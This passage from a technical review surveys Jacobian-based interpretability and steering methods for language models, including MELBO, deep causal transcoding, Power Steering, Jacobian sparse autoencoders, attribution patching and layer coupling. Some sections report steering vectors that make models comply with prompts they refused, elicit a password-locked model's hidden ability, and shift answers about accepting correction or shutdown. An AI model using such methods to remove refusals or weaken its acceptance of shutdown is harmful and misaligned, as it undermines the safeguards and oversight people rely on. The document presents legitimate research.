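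Many of the vectors are uninteresting. When Mack and Turner used a prompt that a 14-billion-parameter model refused, most of the 32 vectors only reworded the refusal. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a replication on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, found several meaningful vectors out of 128. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* points out that this kind of search can reveal unexpected behaviours but isn't guaranteed to find a particular one.

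### Deep causal transcoding

If R is small, Δ(Rv) is approximately RJv, where J is the Jacobian from the source layer to the target layer. MELBO's best direction is then the top right singular vector of J. Mack tried the top few right singular vectors on one prompt in Qwen-1.8B, found that they did nothing interesting at any strength, and concluded that the full optimisation was necessary.

His follow-up, *Deep causal transcoding*, gives a possible reason. It approximates the layers between source and target by a sum of simple features, each of which responds to one input direction vᵢ and writes to one output direction uᵢ:

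Δ(θ) ≈ Σ αᵢ σ(vᵢ · θ) uᵢ.

If the response σ is linear, fitting this sum amounts to factorising the Jacobian. The singular value decomposition recovers the features only if their input directions are mutually perpendicular and their output directions are too. It also limits the number of features to the width of the model, although a model may well use more.

For example, suppose two equally strong features have input directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and perpendicular output directions. The top singular vector is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two input directions, and the second is (0.45, −0.89). A step along the top vector activates both features equally, and a step along the second activates one while suppressing the other, so neither vector isolates a feature.

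A longer step can separate the features if their responses grow faster than the step. Suppose each feature's response is exp(x) − 1, where x is the step's component along its input direction. At length 1, a step halfway between the features still changes the output more than a step along either one (2.04 against 1.90). At length 5, a step along one feature changes the output more than a step halfway between them (149 against 122).

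*Deep causal transcoding* compares linear, quadratic and exponential versions of its method. The quadratic version uses second derivatives, and the exponential version uses the effects of steps of length R. Each version learned a vector from 2 to 16 prompts, and the test measured how much that vector reduced Qwen1.5-7B-Chat's refusals on new prompts. The exponential version did best at every sample size, followed by the quadratic version. The linear version did worst with the exact Jacobian, and better with an approximation from 32 random projections. A separate test used a maths model trained to hide its ability unless given a password. The exponential version raised the model's accuracy from 3% to 23%, compared with 65% when the model was given the password.

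Learning 512 exponential vectors took 5,120 backward passes, compared with 4,096 for the full Jacobian. This took about 30 seconds for a single prompt on one H100 GPU. The method is not guaranteed to find the true features, and it requires choosing R, which computing the singular vectors does not.

### Power Steering

Finding only the strongest singular vectors is much cheaper than computing the full Jacobian. *Power Steering*, a post from March 2026, uses this to search every pair of layers in a model:

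1. Choose a prompt, a source layer and a target layer.
2. Run about five rounds of block power iteration to find the top 12 right singular vectors.
3. Add each vector to the source layer at a chosen strength and measure how far the model's next-token distribution moves, using KL divergence.
4. Generate text with the vectors that move it by more than 0.5, and read the results.

The Jacobian here has one column for each coordinate of the added vector and one row for each target coordinate at each position. Effects at different target positions therefore can't cancel, whereas they can when we sum over target positions to fit a J-lens.

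According to the post, each layer pair takes about 15 forward passes, with three in each of five rounds. A batch of all 12 vectors counts as one pass. Mapping every pair in Qwen3-8B for one prompt took about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs.

For a prompt that Qwen3-8B refused, the top vector at each of several source layers made it comply. At one source layer, the top vectors for two different target layers had a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the vector hardly depended on the target layer. The vectors from different source layers had the same effect on behaviour but pointed in different directions.

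### Comparison with CAA and MELBO

The post also compared the methods on Qwen3-14B, using questions about accepting correction or shutdown. Power Steering and MELBO each learned 12 vectors from one prompt, while CAA used 150 labelled prompts. Both unsupervised methods changed the answers more than CAA did. However, at high strengths they made the model fail to choose an answer more often, which CAA never did. Every method moved the median prompt in the intended direction but left many prompts on the wrong side.

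CAA was at a disadvantage in this test because it produced only one vector, while each unsupervised method had 12, of which the most effective was chosen based on its effect on evaluation prompts. This choice also required knowing which answer counted as which behaviour, so only the search for vectors was free of labels.

*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) extended the comparison to seven of Anthropic's evaluations of advanced AI risks, again on Qwen3-14B. It measured steering by the difference between the logits of the two answers at the first token, and by a language model's judgement of sampled text. Power Steering and MELBO steered more strongly than CAA within an evaluation and transferred better to other evaluations. Power Steering closely matched MELBO on the logit measure, but MELBO did modestly better on sampled text.

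This agreement is surprising given how poorly the linear version did in *Deep causal transcoding*. Several differences between the tests could explain it, including the model, the behaviours and how each study selected its vectors. A single logit difference is also easy to change, since a vector can shift the first token without changing the rest of the answer. The gap on sampled text suggests that the nonlinear search still has some advantage, though it takes more compute per layer pair.

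### Singular vectors of an average Jacobian

A direction found from one prompt may work only on similar prompts. Averaging the Jacobians across prompts before finding a direction should favour directions with a consistent effect, since inconsistent responses partly cancel.

An unfinished LessWrong exploration looked for directions that change behaviour in the base Gemma-4-31B model. It began with the ordinary singular vectors of averaged Jacobians to the final residual stream. A few directions appeared to dominate, but steering along them had very little effect. Gemma's final normalisation shrinks some coordinates about 30 times more than others, so a large change in the residual stream can have almost no effect on the logits.

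When the author measured the change in the logits instead, the top directions in the early layers slightly raised the scores of a huge number of tokens, many of which never occurred in the sample text. To avoid this, the author switched to the square root of the KL divergence, which gives little weight to unlikely tokens. To second order, raising a token's logit by 1 produces a KL divergence of 0.125 if its probability is 50%, but only 0.0000005 if its probability is one in a million. The directions that maximise this measure are no longer singular vectors, so the author found them by optimisation. Three different starting points nearly always led to the same direction.

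Comparing the layers suggested an early block, a middle block starting around layer 25, and a very short block at the end. The author expected directions in the early block to concern individual tokens and those in the middle block to concern broader meaning, but described only two directions, both from layer 30.

| Direction at layer 30 | One sign | Opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | British spelling, emotion and personal narrative | Modern business language |
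| Second | Casual and childlike language | Academic and legal language |

Steering along the strongest direction changed the subject of a continuation about an English village from its manor and church to new homes and businesses. Steering along the second made the model begin explaining a tenancy agreement's rules in a child's vocabulary. The author suggests that the strongest direction represents what kind of document the text comes from, which would help a base model predict the next word.

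Neither direction has a simple label. The first combines British spelling with emotional language, perhaps because the model was trained on a lot of Victorian fiction. The casual side of the second promotes "yummy" and "grandma" along with "booze" and "sexy", and the author found no single description that fits all of these words.

These examples don't show that averaging gives better steering vectors. In *Power Steering*, summing the Jacobians from 32 prompts produced vectors that performed about as well as those from one prompt.

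### Choosing the strength

The Jacobian ranks directions by the effect of a very small step, and this ranking can be wrong for a larger one. The two-input network from the start of the report is an example. At (1, 1), the singular vectors of its Jacobian point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). These four steps all have the same length.

| Step | Predicted size of the output change | Actual size |
|---|---|---|
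| (2, 2) | 19.0 | 35.4 |
| (−2, −2) | 19.0 | 6.7 |
| (2, −2) | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| (−2, 2) | 6.3 | 3.6 |

One sign of the stronger direction has five times the effect of the other, and one sign of the weaker direction has more effect than the less effective sign of the stronger. Similarly, in the map of Qwen3-8B, lower-ranked vectors sometimes moved the prediction most, and many vectors worked with only one sign. The map tested only one sign of each vector, so it probably missed some useful ones.

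The right strength also depends on the layer. *Power Steering* first used steering vectors of length 10 at every layer. MLP outputs in Qwen3-8B have lengths of 5 to 15 in the early layers and 100 to 700 in the late ones, so vectors of length 10 produced nonsense early in the model and had little effect later. Setting the length to 0.35 times that of the residual stream made the results more consistent, though steering at very early layers could still produce incoherent text.

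Normalisation helps explain why coherence breaks down. Suppose we add a vector perpendicular to the residual stream and then rescale the result to the stream's original length. The original content shrinks to 94% of its size if the added vector is 0.35 times as long as the stream, and to 32% if it is three times as long. In the second case, the later layers receive much less information about the prompt.

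Mack and Turner adjusted R by hand. In most of their examples, they found a middle range in which the text changed substantially but stayed fluent. Random vectors of the same length usually reworded the answer or left it unchanged, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the effect.

*Deep causal transcoding* chooses R more systematically. It takes steps in random directions, compares the true changes with the Jacobian's predictions, and increases R until the squared error reaches a set threshold. The method deliberately chooses a strength at which the first-order approximation is noticeably wrong, on the reasoning that important computations pass through nonlinear gates, which a tiny step barely affects. The same threshold worked for several models, but it gave too small an R for a model with extra safety training, where R had to be multiplied by four.

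Other approaches change how we apply the vector. Dang and Ngo (2026) describe earlier work that rotates the activation instead of adding to it. Rotation should keep the activation's length constant, but they report that the practical implementation did not, and that generation could collapse, particularly in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Fixed vectors also cannot adapt when the most effective direction varies between activations. To address this, *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time* (2026) trains a function that scores how strongly an activation expresses a concept, then steers along the gradient of that score at each activation.

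### Prompts with a decision to make

*Power Steering* worked best on prompts where the model was balanced between two responses, such as refusing and complying. If two answers are equally likely, changing their logit difference by 2 raises one from 50% to 88%. If one answer already has a probability of 99.9%, the same change against it lowers that probability only to 99.3%. The vector can therefore have the same effect on the logits in both cases but change the answer in only one.

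The method also brought out abilities that a prompt did not normally trigger. Qwen3-1.7B-Base usually guessed when given arithmetic problems in a short format, and its accuracy was about 6%. The best vector from a search over 378 layer pairs made the model show its working and raised accuracy to 90%. Wider tests of this vector gave mixed results.

| Problems | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
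| Similar to the original prompt | 7.5% | 80.0% |
| Two-digit addition | 0.0% | 71.2% |
| Chained operations | 11.2% | 83.8% |
| Easy word problems | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Hard word problems | 79.0% | 68.0% |

The model could already do direct multiplication with 97.5% accuracy, so the vector may mainly have helped it handle the format. The score on hard word problems may be lower because the vector's strength was chosen for the short problems.

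On story and coding prompts, the vectors mostly changed style or formatting. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so changing the activations may alter the wording without clearly changing the behaviour. But one low-ranked vector sometimes made Qwen3-8B refuse a harmless role-play request, so a prompt without an obvious decision can still reveal an unexpected response.

### Strong directions without a clear meaning

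Mack and Turner argue that a direction with an unusually large effect must be important because later layers evidently use it. The effect shows that later layers respond to the direction, but the response may mix several features or differ between prompts.

In the arithmetic experiment, the best vector was the second strongest for its layer pair. On similar arithmetic prompts, the activation's component along this vector was 3.7 times as large as that along a typical random direction. For the strongest vector, the ratio was 0.34, so the Jacobian was most sensitive to a direction that was hardly present in the activations.

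Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, report a more direct problem. They measured how the loss for a desired first token curves as the steering vector changes. Apart from a constant, the main term is

E[Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J],

where J is now the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits and p is the predicted distribution. The strongest directions of this matrix, which they call sharp, are those that change the predictions most on average. As with the average of JᵀJ, a direction can rank highly without having a consistent effect across prompts.

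Steering with only the part of each CAA vector that lay along the 15 sharpest directions shifted behaviour the wrong way more often than not. This happened in all 36 conditions (three models, four behaviours and three layers for each combination), with 53% to 100% of shifts going against the intended behaviour. Removing this part from the CAA vector, usually 1–5% of its squared length, improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested.

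Azizi and colleagues attribute the reversals to the Jacobian amplifying sharp directions erratically from one input to another. This could account for the rates near 50%, but a rate of 100% is a consistent effect, so the direction did carry information about the behaviour in those cases. The full CAA vectors also had the wrong sign at most layers for three of the four behaviours, and the sharp parts may have inherited this error. The study did not test layer-to-layer singular vectors, but it gives a good reason to check a strong direction on several prompts before naming it.

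Several different directions may have the same effect on behaviour. In *Deep causal transcoding*, 240 of the 512 vectors from one run reduced refusals, but their average absolute cosine similarity was only 0.36. Adding their average worked better than adding a typical vector from the set but worse than adding the best one. This is hard to explain if the vectors were all noisy copies of a single direction.

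Individual singular vectors can also be arbitrary. When two gains are exactly equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane of their singular vectors is equally valid, so the plane can be meaningful even if the particular vectors returned by the algorithm are not. In the Power Steering experiments, the gains after about the fifth were nearly equal.

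## Tracing connections between learned features

The Jacobian between two layers' raw activations is hard to read because a model spreads each concept over many coordinates and uses each coordinate for many concepts. Almost every entry is therefore nonzero, and no single entry describes how one concept affects another. Suppose a layer doubles the part of its input along (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the part along (0.8, −0.6) unchanged. Its Jacobian has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64), so all four entries are nonzero even though the layer acts on each direction separately. If we use these two directions as the coordinates for both input and output, the rows become (2, 0) and (0, 1), and each nonzero entry connects one input direction to one output direction.

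The singular value decomposition would also find these two directions, but in a language model it gives different ones in every context and never more than the model's width. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a single, larger set of directions for all contexts. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature activations s, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

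s = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In a k-sparse autoencoder, φ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a type of word.

With one SAE on a layer's input and another on its output, we can differentiate each output feature with respect to each input feature. Each entry of the resulting Jacobian is a candidate connection between an input feature and an output feature. However, ordinary SAEs are trained only to reconstruct activations from a few features, so each active output feature may still depend on most of the active input features.

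### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train the two SAEs together so that few strong connections link them. They place one k-sparse autoencoder on the input x of an MLP and another on its output y. The function they differentiate starts from the input features, keeps the k largest, decodes them, runs the MLP and encodes the result as output features. If J is the Jacobian of this function, the training loss is

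MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|.

The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the reconstructions. The third penalises connections, and setting λ to zero gives two ordinary SAEs. The penalty favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. For instance, four entries of 0.5 have the same sum of squares as a single entry of 1, but twice the penalty. Every decoder direction has length 1, so the SAEs can't reduce the penalty by rescaling their features.

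With 32,000 features on each side, J has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens, but nearly all are zero. An inactive input feature does not pass the step that keeps the k largest, and an inactive output feature stays at zero under a small change. Only entries that pair an active input with an active output can be nonzero, so there are at most k² per token. For k = 32, that is 1,024.

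Automatic differentiation would still need k backward passes to compute these entries. For a simple MLP with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, Farnik and colleagues derive them directly:

J_active = (W_enc W₂) D (W₁ W_dec).

Here W_enc contains only the rows for the active output features, W_dec contains only the columns for the active input features, and D is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of each hidden unit's activation function. On a model with 70 million parameters, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty added only about 9% to the time needed to train two SAEs.

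A larger λ makes the connections sparser but eventually worsens the reconstructions, almost entirely those of the output SAE. In Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, a λ of about 0.5 made the Jacobian much sparser. At that setting, replacing the activations with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than with ordinary SAEs. In two smaller models, every measure of quality declined once λ rose above 1. The features remained about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs in a test where a language model describes each feature and then uses the description to judge which tokens activate it.

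One of the strongest connections in Pythia-410M linked two features that both responded to the start of a negative contraction, such as "didn" before "'t". The examples for another strong connection contained the word "there". In one example, the Jacobian entry reached 0.33 and the output feature's activation reached 4.7, but the input feature's activation never exceeded 0.57. To first order, the input feature therefore contributed at most 0.19 of the 4.7, which shows that a strong connection can contribute little in a given context.

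The connections were also fairly steady in strength. In the same layer, a pair's entry had, on average, a mean absolute value of 0.0019 and a standard deviation of 0.0009 across the tokens where both features were active. The median pair was active together only six times in the sample, so these estimates are rough for most pairs.

Farnik and colleagues repeated the analysis on transformers with random weights to check whether the sparse connections came from training. The trained models had much sparser Jacobians with both ordinary and Jacobian SAEs, and the penalty also increased sparsity more in the trained models. By contrast, earlier work had found that ordinary SAEs get similar interpretability scores on trained and random transformers. Sparse connections may therefore be better evidence of learned structure than interpretable features are.

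The researchers also tested whether the Jacobian predicts the effects of larger changes. They lowered one input feature's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5). For 97.7% of pairs in Pythia-410M, the size of the change in the output feature nearly matched the Jacobian entry. They then traced each output feature's response over the whole normal range of one input feature. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to a threshold and straight beyond it, and 2% had other shapes. Most failed predictions came from input features close to a threshold, where the change switched the output feature off.

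These tests changed one feature at a time and covered only pairs in which both features were active. A function such as s₁s₂ would pass them because it is linear in each variable, even though the effect of s₁ depends entirely on s₂. The tests also don't show whether a larger change would switch on an inactive output feature, whose Jacobian entries are zero by construction. The method handles one MLP at a time, and its fast formula doesn't cover the gated MLPs in most recent models.

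### Attribution patching

Researchers often trace a behaviour through a whole model with activation patching. They run the model on a prompt that produces the behaviour and on an altered prompt, copy one component's activation from the altered run into the original run, and record the change in an output such as a logit difference. Testing each component takes a separate forward pass. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count each MLP neuron once per token, which gives 2.7 billion neurons to test for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

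Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a component's activation is a in the original run and a′ in the altered run, the estimated change in the output M is

(a′ − a) · ∇M(a).

For example, let M be the second output of the two-input network, x₂ + max(0, x₁ + x₂)². At (1, 1) its gradient is (4, 5). Suppose the altered run has the values (2, 0).

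| Patched value | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, from 1 to 2 | 4 | 5 |
| x₂, from 1 to 0 | −5 | −4 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

Each single-value estimate is off by 1. The actual effects of the two separate patches add up to 1, but patching both values changes the output by −1. Therefore, even when the effects of separate patches are exact, their sum doesn't always equal the effect of patching both values.

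Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching can miss an important component. One is saturation, which also affects token attribution. Suppose a logit difference is twice the attention weight on one token. In the original run, that token's score is 5 above the point where its weight would be 50%, so the weight is 99.3%. Patching the head's query removes this margin and lowers the weight to 50%. The logit difference falls by 0.99, but attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.07. Their fix recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses derivatives only for the rest of the model, which correctly predicts the fall of 0.99 in this example. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

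The other problem is that positive and negative effects can cancel. If a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, its total effect is 1. A 10% error in the indirect effect, −9.9 instead of −9, reduces the estimated total to 0.1. To avoid this, the researchers repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. When they block the layer that carries the −9.9, the estimate is 10, so the average is no longer close to zero.

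They call the method with both fixes AtP\*. On Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, and the fixes recovered some that it missed. They evaluated how well the methods ranked components, not how accurately the methods estimated each effect. They recommend confirming the top-ranked components with activation patching, which removes false positives. To estimate how much the method could have missed, they also patched random subsets of the remaining components and calculated an upper bound on those components' effects.

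Later researchers have used similar estimates to find circuits, the sets of components and connections behind a behaviour, with mixed results. One such method, edge attribution patching, scores connections instead of components. In preliminary tests for *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors with balanced parentheses, this and similar approximations did not produce reasonably faithful circuits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which it describes as more accurate than the plain method.

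*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing a prediction's score among the inputs to each layer. The paper tests this on indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with the right name. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the change raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956.

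Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the layers after the patched component. For MLP neurons, the second derivative through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore add the second-order term

½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. A second backward pass gives Hδ without building H. In the two-input example, this term is 1 for each single patch and 0 for the joint patch, which makes all three estimates exact. For larger changes, they divide the path from a to a′ into several steps and apply the correction at each one.

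They measured the average error for the five components with the largest actual effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. These are five of their 14 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
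| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well in the first two rows. In the third, a single step overshoots because the change in activation is too large. On the factual recall tasks, going from one step to five hardly reduced the error, even though the estimate should converge to the actual effect with enough steps. These tasks may therefore have a source of error that curvature does not explain. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of the comparison because it scores different components.

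The plain method was already accurate for individual SAE features. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features at each of two GPT-2 layers and found a correlation above 0.999 between the method's estimates and activation patching. The correction removed more than 80% of the small remaining error. The plain method's accuracy on single features is consistent with Kramár and colleagues' expectation that gradient methods work better on small components than on whole layers.

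### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use derivatives to connect features throughout a model. They first train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replace the MLPs with these features and call the result a replacement model.

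An attribution graph describes the replacement model's computation on one prompt. According to the documentation of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for the method, the graph gives the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error node on each of the other features and on each output logit. Error nodes represent the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder does not reproduce.

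With the MLPs replaced, the only nonlinear steps on a direct path between two features are the attention weights and the normalisation divisors. As the summary *Paper of the Day* explains, the method freezes both at their values for the prompt, which makes the effects between features linear. If s is the source feature's activation, d its decoder direction, e the target feature's encoder direction, and J⁺ the resulting detached Jacobian, the weight of the edge is

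s × (e · J⁺d).

Adding up all the edges into a feature, plus a constant, gives that feature's input before its own threshold.

For example, suppose the source feature has an activation of 3. Each unit of activation contributes 0.2 to the target through the residual stream and, before the attention weight is applied, 0.8 through an attention head. If the head gives the source's position a weight of 0.5, the edge is 3 × (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.8. Now suppose the head also copies other information from that position, which contributes 4 before the attention weight is applied, and that the head attends there because of the source feature. If removing the feature lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.1, the target loses another 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The total loss is 3.4, almost twice the edge.

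The graph therefore shows what the heads move between positions but not why they attend where they do. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, another summary, lists this among the method's limits. It adds that features that prevent an output are hard to interpret, and that only about 25% of prompts give a satisfying explanation. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) likewise says the graphs partially reveal a model's steps.

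A graph can also misrepresent the original model, because the transcoder's features only approximate the MLPs. We can test an edge by changing the source feature in the model and measuring the effect, and *circuit-tracer* includes tools for this. The attention weights and divisors come from one prompt, so the edge between the same two features can differ in another prompt. To find a recurring connection, we have to compare graphs from many prompts. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

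### Choosing directions before training the dictionary

All of these connections depend on which features the dictionary contains. An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct activations as accurately as possible, so it may spend features on high-variance directions that hardly affect the output. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, address this with the averaged Jacobian from the J-lens. They compute its singular value decomposition, keep the r input directions with the largest gains, and project each activation h onto them:

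h_live = VVᵀh.

The columns of V are the directions they keep. They call these directions live and the rest quiet. In most of their tests on layers 12 and 20 of Gemma-2 2B, they kept 1,536 of the 2,304 directions.

They also designed a new kind of SAE, the matched filter SAE. It applies a learned linear map and offset to the activation, then uses one direction per feature both to detect the feature and to rebuild it. To evaluate both ideas, they trained simple classifiers that each used only a few features or coordinates. The classification tasks came from SAEBench, which has 36, including topics, sentiment and languages, and SAE Probes, which has 113. The SAE comparisons below use dictionaries of about 16,000 features, with 40 or 80 active at a time.

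| Comparison | SAEBench | SAE Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Projected activations against original ones, without an SAE | Better at both layers | Similar at layer 12, slightly better at layer 20 |
| Matched filter SAE against existing SAEs | Better in all four settings | Marginally better |
| Matched filter SAE with projection against the same SAE without it | Better in one of four settings, similar in the others | Similar |

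Most of the improvement over existing SAEs therefore came from the new architecture, not from the Jacobian. An existing design, the Matryoshka SAE, did better than the matched filter SAEs on SAE Probes at layer 20 with a dictionary twice as large as theirs.

The quiet directions still affect the model's predictions. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues measured prediction quality on a scale where 0% means setting the whole activation to zero and 100% means leaving it unchanged. Removing only the quiet directions lowered quality to 95% at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20. When they added the quiet part back to the SAE's reconstruction of the live part, quality was 99%. Some quiet directions may have strong effects that cancel out in the average Jacobian.

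The comparisons do not include a projection onto 1,536 directions chosen some other way, such as those with the highest variance. Without one, we can't tell how much of the gain on SAEBench came from using the Jacobian to choose the directions and how much from removing a third of the dimensions.

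## Comparing Jacobians across layers, tokens and models

We can also look for patterns in the Jacobians themselves, before using a vocabulary or a learned dictionary to attach words or features to them. For example, we can check whether two layers respond most strongly to the same directions. The result depends on which matrices we compare and how we measure their agreement.

### Transformer block coupling

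Aubry and colleagues first posted their study of transformer block coupling in 2024, and the latest version dates from 2025. They compute a Jacobian for each block and each pair of source and target positions, leaving out the identity. To compare one of these matrices, J, with another, J′, they take the K strongest output directions of J′ as the columns of U′ and its K strongest input directions as the columns of V′. They then compute

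A = U′ᵀ J V′.

If the two matrices have the same top singular vectors in the same order, A is a diagonal matrix containing J's own K largest gains. The coupling score measures how close A is to that diagonal matrix, S:

c = 1 − ‖A − S‖ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K),

where ‖A − S‖ is the Frobenius norm and the σ's are J's gains.

For example, suppose J has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and K is 2. If J′ has rows (6, 0) and (0, 5), its singular vectors match J's and the score is 1, even though the gains differ. If J′ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), its singular vectors come in the opposite order. A then has 1 and 3 on its diagonal instead of 3 and 1, and the score falls to 1 − 2.83/4 = 0.29.

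Aubry and colleagues measured coupling across depth by comparing the Jacobian matrices for one token's effect on itself in different layers. They measured coupling across tokens by comparing these matrices for different tokens, or by comparing matrices that share only a source or only a target. They examined more than 30 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Coupling was strong for tokens' effects on themselves but varied from pair to pair for effects between tokens. In two Pythia models, coupling grew throughout training and became strongest between neighbouring layers.

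The score is hard to interpret on its own because complete disagreement does not always give zero. When A is zero, the score is 1 − 1/√K if J has K equal gains (0.68 for K = 10 and 0.95 for K = 400), but close to 0 if one gain dominates. A model whose gains are more equal can therefore score higher without its layers agreeing more. Plots of A avoid this problem and clearly separate trained models from untrained ones.

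### Coupling and benchmark scores

Aubry and colleagues averaged the coupling across layers for each model and compared the average with the model's score on a public leaderboard. Coupling accounted for about 80% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.8), more than parameter count, depth or width did. They used a subset of the prompts for these measurements and stored some models' weights at reduced precision to save memory.

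Coupling might help a model generalise, but the correlation could also arise because longer training increases both coupling and performance. The Pythia models, trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, scored between 33 and 39, while Llama-3 8B, trained on 15 trillion, scored 62. The study did not compare coupling with the amount of training data. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so they are not independent cases.

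Coupling correlated even more strongly with accuracy in three small image transformers (R² = 0.93). However, the data points were checkpoints from three training runs, and almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with accuracy across them. A better experiment would increase coupling directly while keeping the data and training time fixed.

### Whether each layer reads what the last one wrote

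In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every block in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, including the identity term. They compared each block's 64 strongest output directions with the next block's 64 strongest input directions. The overlap was at or near chance level, which is about 0.016 on a scale where 1 means the two sets span the same space.

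This finding does not directly contradict coupling, which compares inputs with inputs and outputs with outputs. But the two are hard to reconcile in Llama's late layers, where a block's own input and output directions overlapped by about 0.55. If neighbouring blocks had the same output directions, one block's outputs would also overlap with the next block's inputs by about 0.55.

The disagreement may come from how the two studies computed their Jacobians. Fernando and Guitchounts passed each activation through the block alone, as if the prompt had only one token, so every attention head gave that token a weight of 1. If a head gives the token a weight of 0.05 in the real prompt, this method overstates what the head copies from it by a factor of 20. The method also omits any change in the attention weights. Applying both measures to the same matrices would show whether the findings conflict.

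Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the blocks' Jacobians to estimate how many directions carry a disturbance from the first layer to the last. Their measure, the effective rank, equals k when k gains are equal and the rest are zero. It was about 7 in Llama and 6 in Gemma. In OLMo it was 326 before training and about 42 afterwards, so training accounts for much of the narrowing in OLMo.

Comparing the singular vectors of such products requires more care. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) proves that if a matrix A has widely separated gains, then for many matrices B the product AB has nearly the same top output directions as A. Suppose A has rows (100, 0) and (0, 1), and B has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The strongest output direction is (1, 0) for A and (0.40, 0.91) for B. For AB, it is within 1.3 degrees of A's. Two long-range Jacobians that end with the same layers can therefore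 share output directions even if their earlier layers are unrelated. Aubry and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing single blocks.

### Phases across depth

Some researchers use the gains at each layer to divide a model into stages. Vo and Tong (2025), in *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers*, computed separate Jacobians for the attention and MLP parts of each layer in GPT-2. They used up to 600 sentences from a small Shakespeare corpus and took derivatives only at the last token. The largest gain was high in the first and last layers and typically between 15 and 45 in the middle layers. Vo and Tong suggest that the model first extracts features, then refines them, then prepares its output.

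The layer gains are very little evidence for three phases of computation. They come from one 12-layer model and one style of text, with no untrained model for comparison. Any curve that is high at both ends can be divided into three parts, and the size of a gain doesn't tell us what the layer computes. The first layer's high gain could also come partly from normalisation, whose derivative is larger when the incoming vector is short.

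Vo and Tong also divide the second-largest gain by the largest, and find a higher ratio for attention than for the MLPs. They take this to mean that attention concentrates its response in fewer directions, but a higher ratio means that the top two gains are closer together, so the response is less concentrated in the top direction relative to the second. For example, gains of 10 and 1 are more concentrated than gains of 10 and 9, but have a ratio of 0.1 rather than 0.9.

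In Llama, Fernando and Guitchounts also found that the middle layers differ from the early and late ones. The ratio of the largest gain to the smallest was about a million in the early layers, between 100 and 1,000 in the middle, and 100,000 or more in the late layers. But the overlap between a block's own input and output directions rose fairly steadily, from 0.04 near the start to 0.70 near the end, so the number of phases depends on the measure. After they subtracted the identity, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 in every layer. The rise therefore mostly reflects the identity's growing share of the Jacobian.

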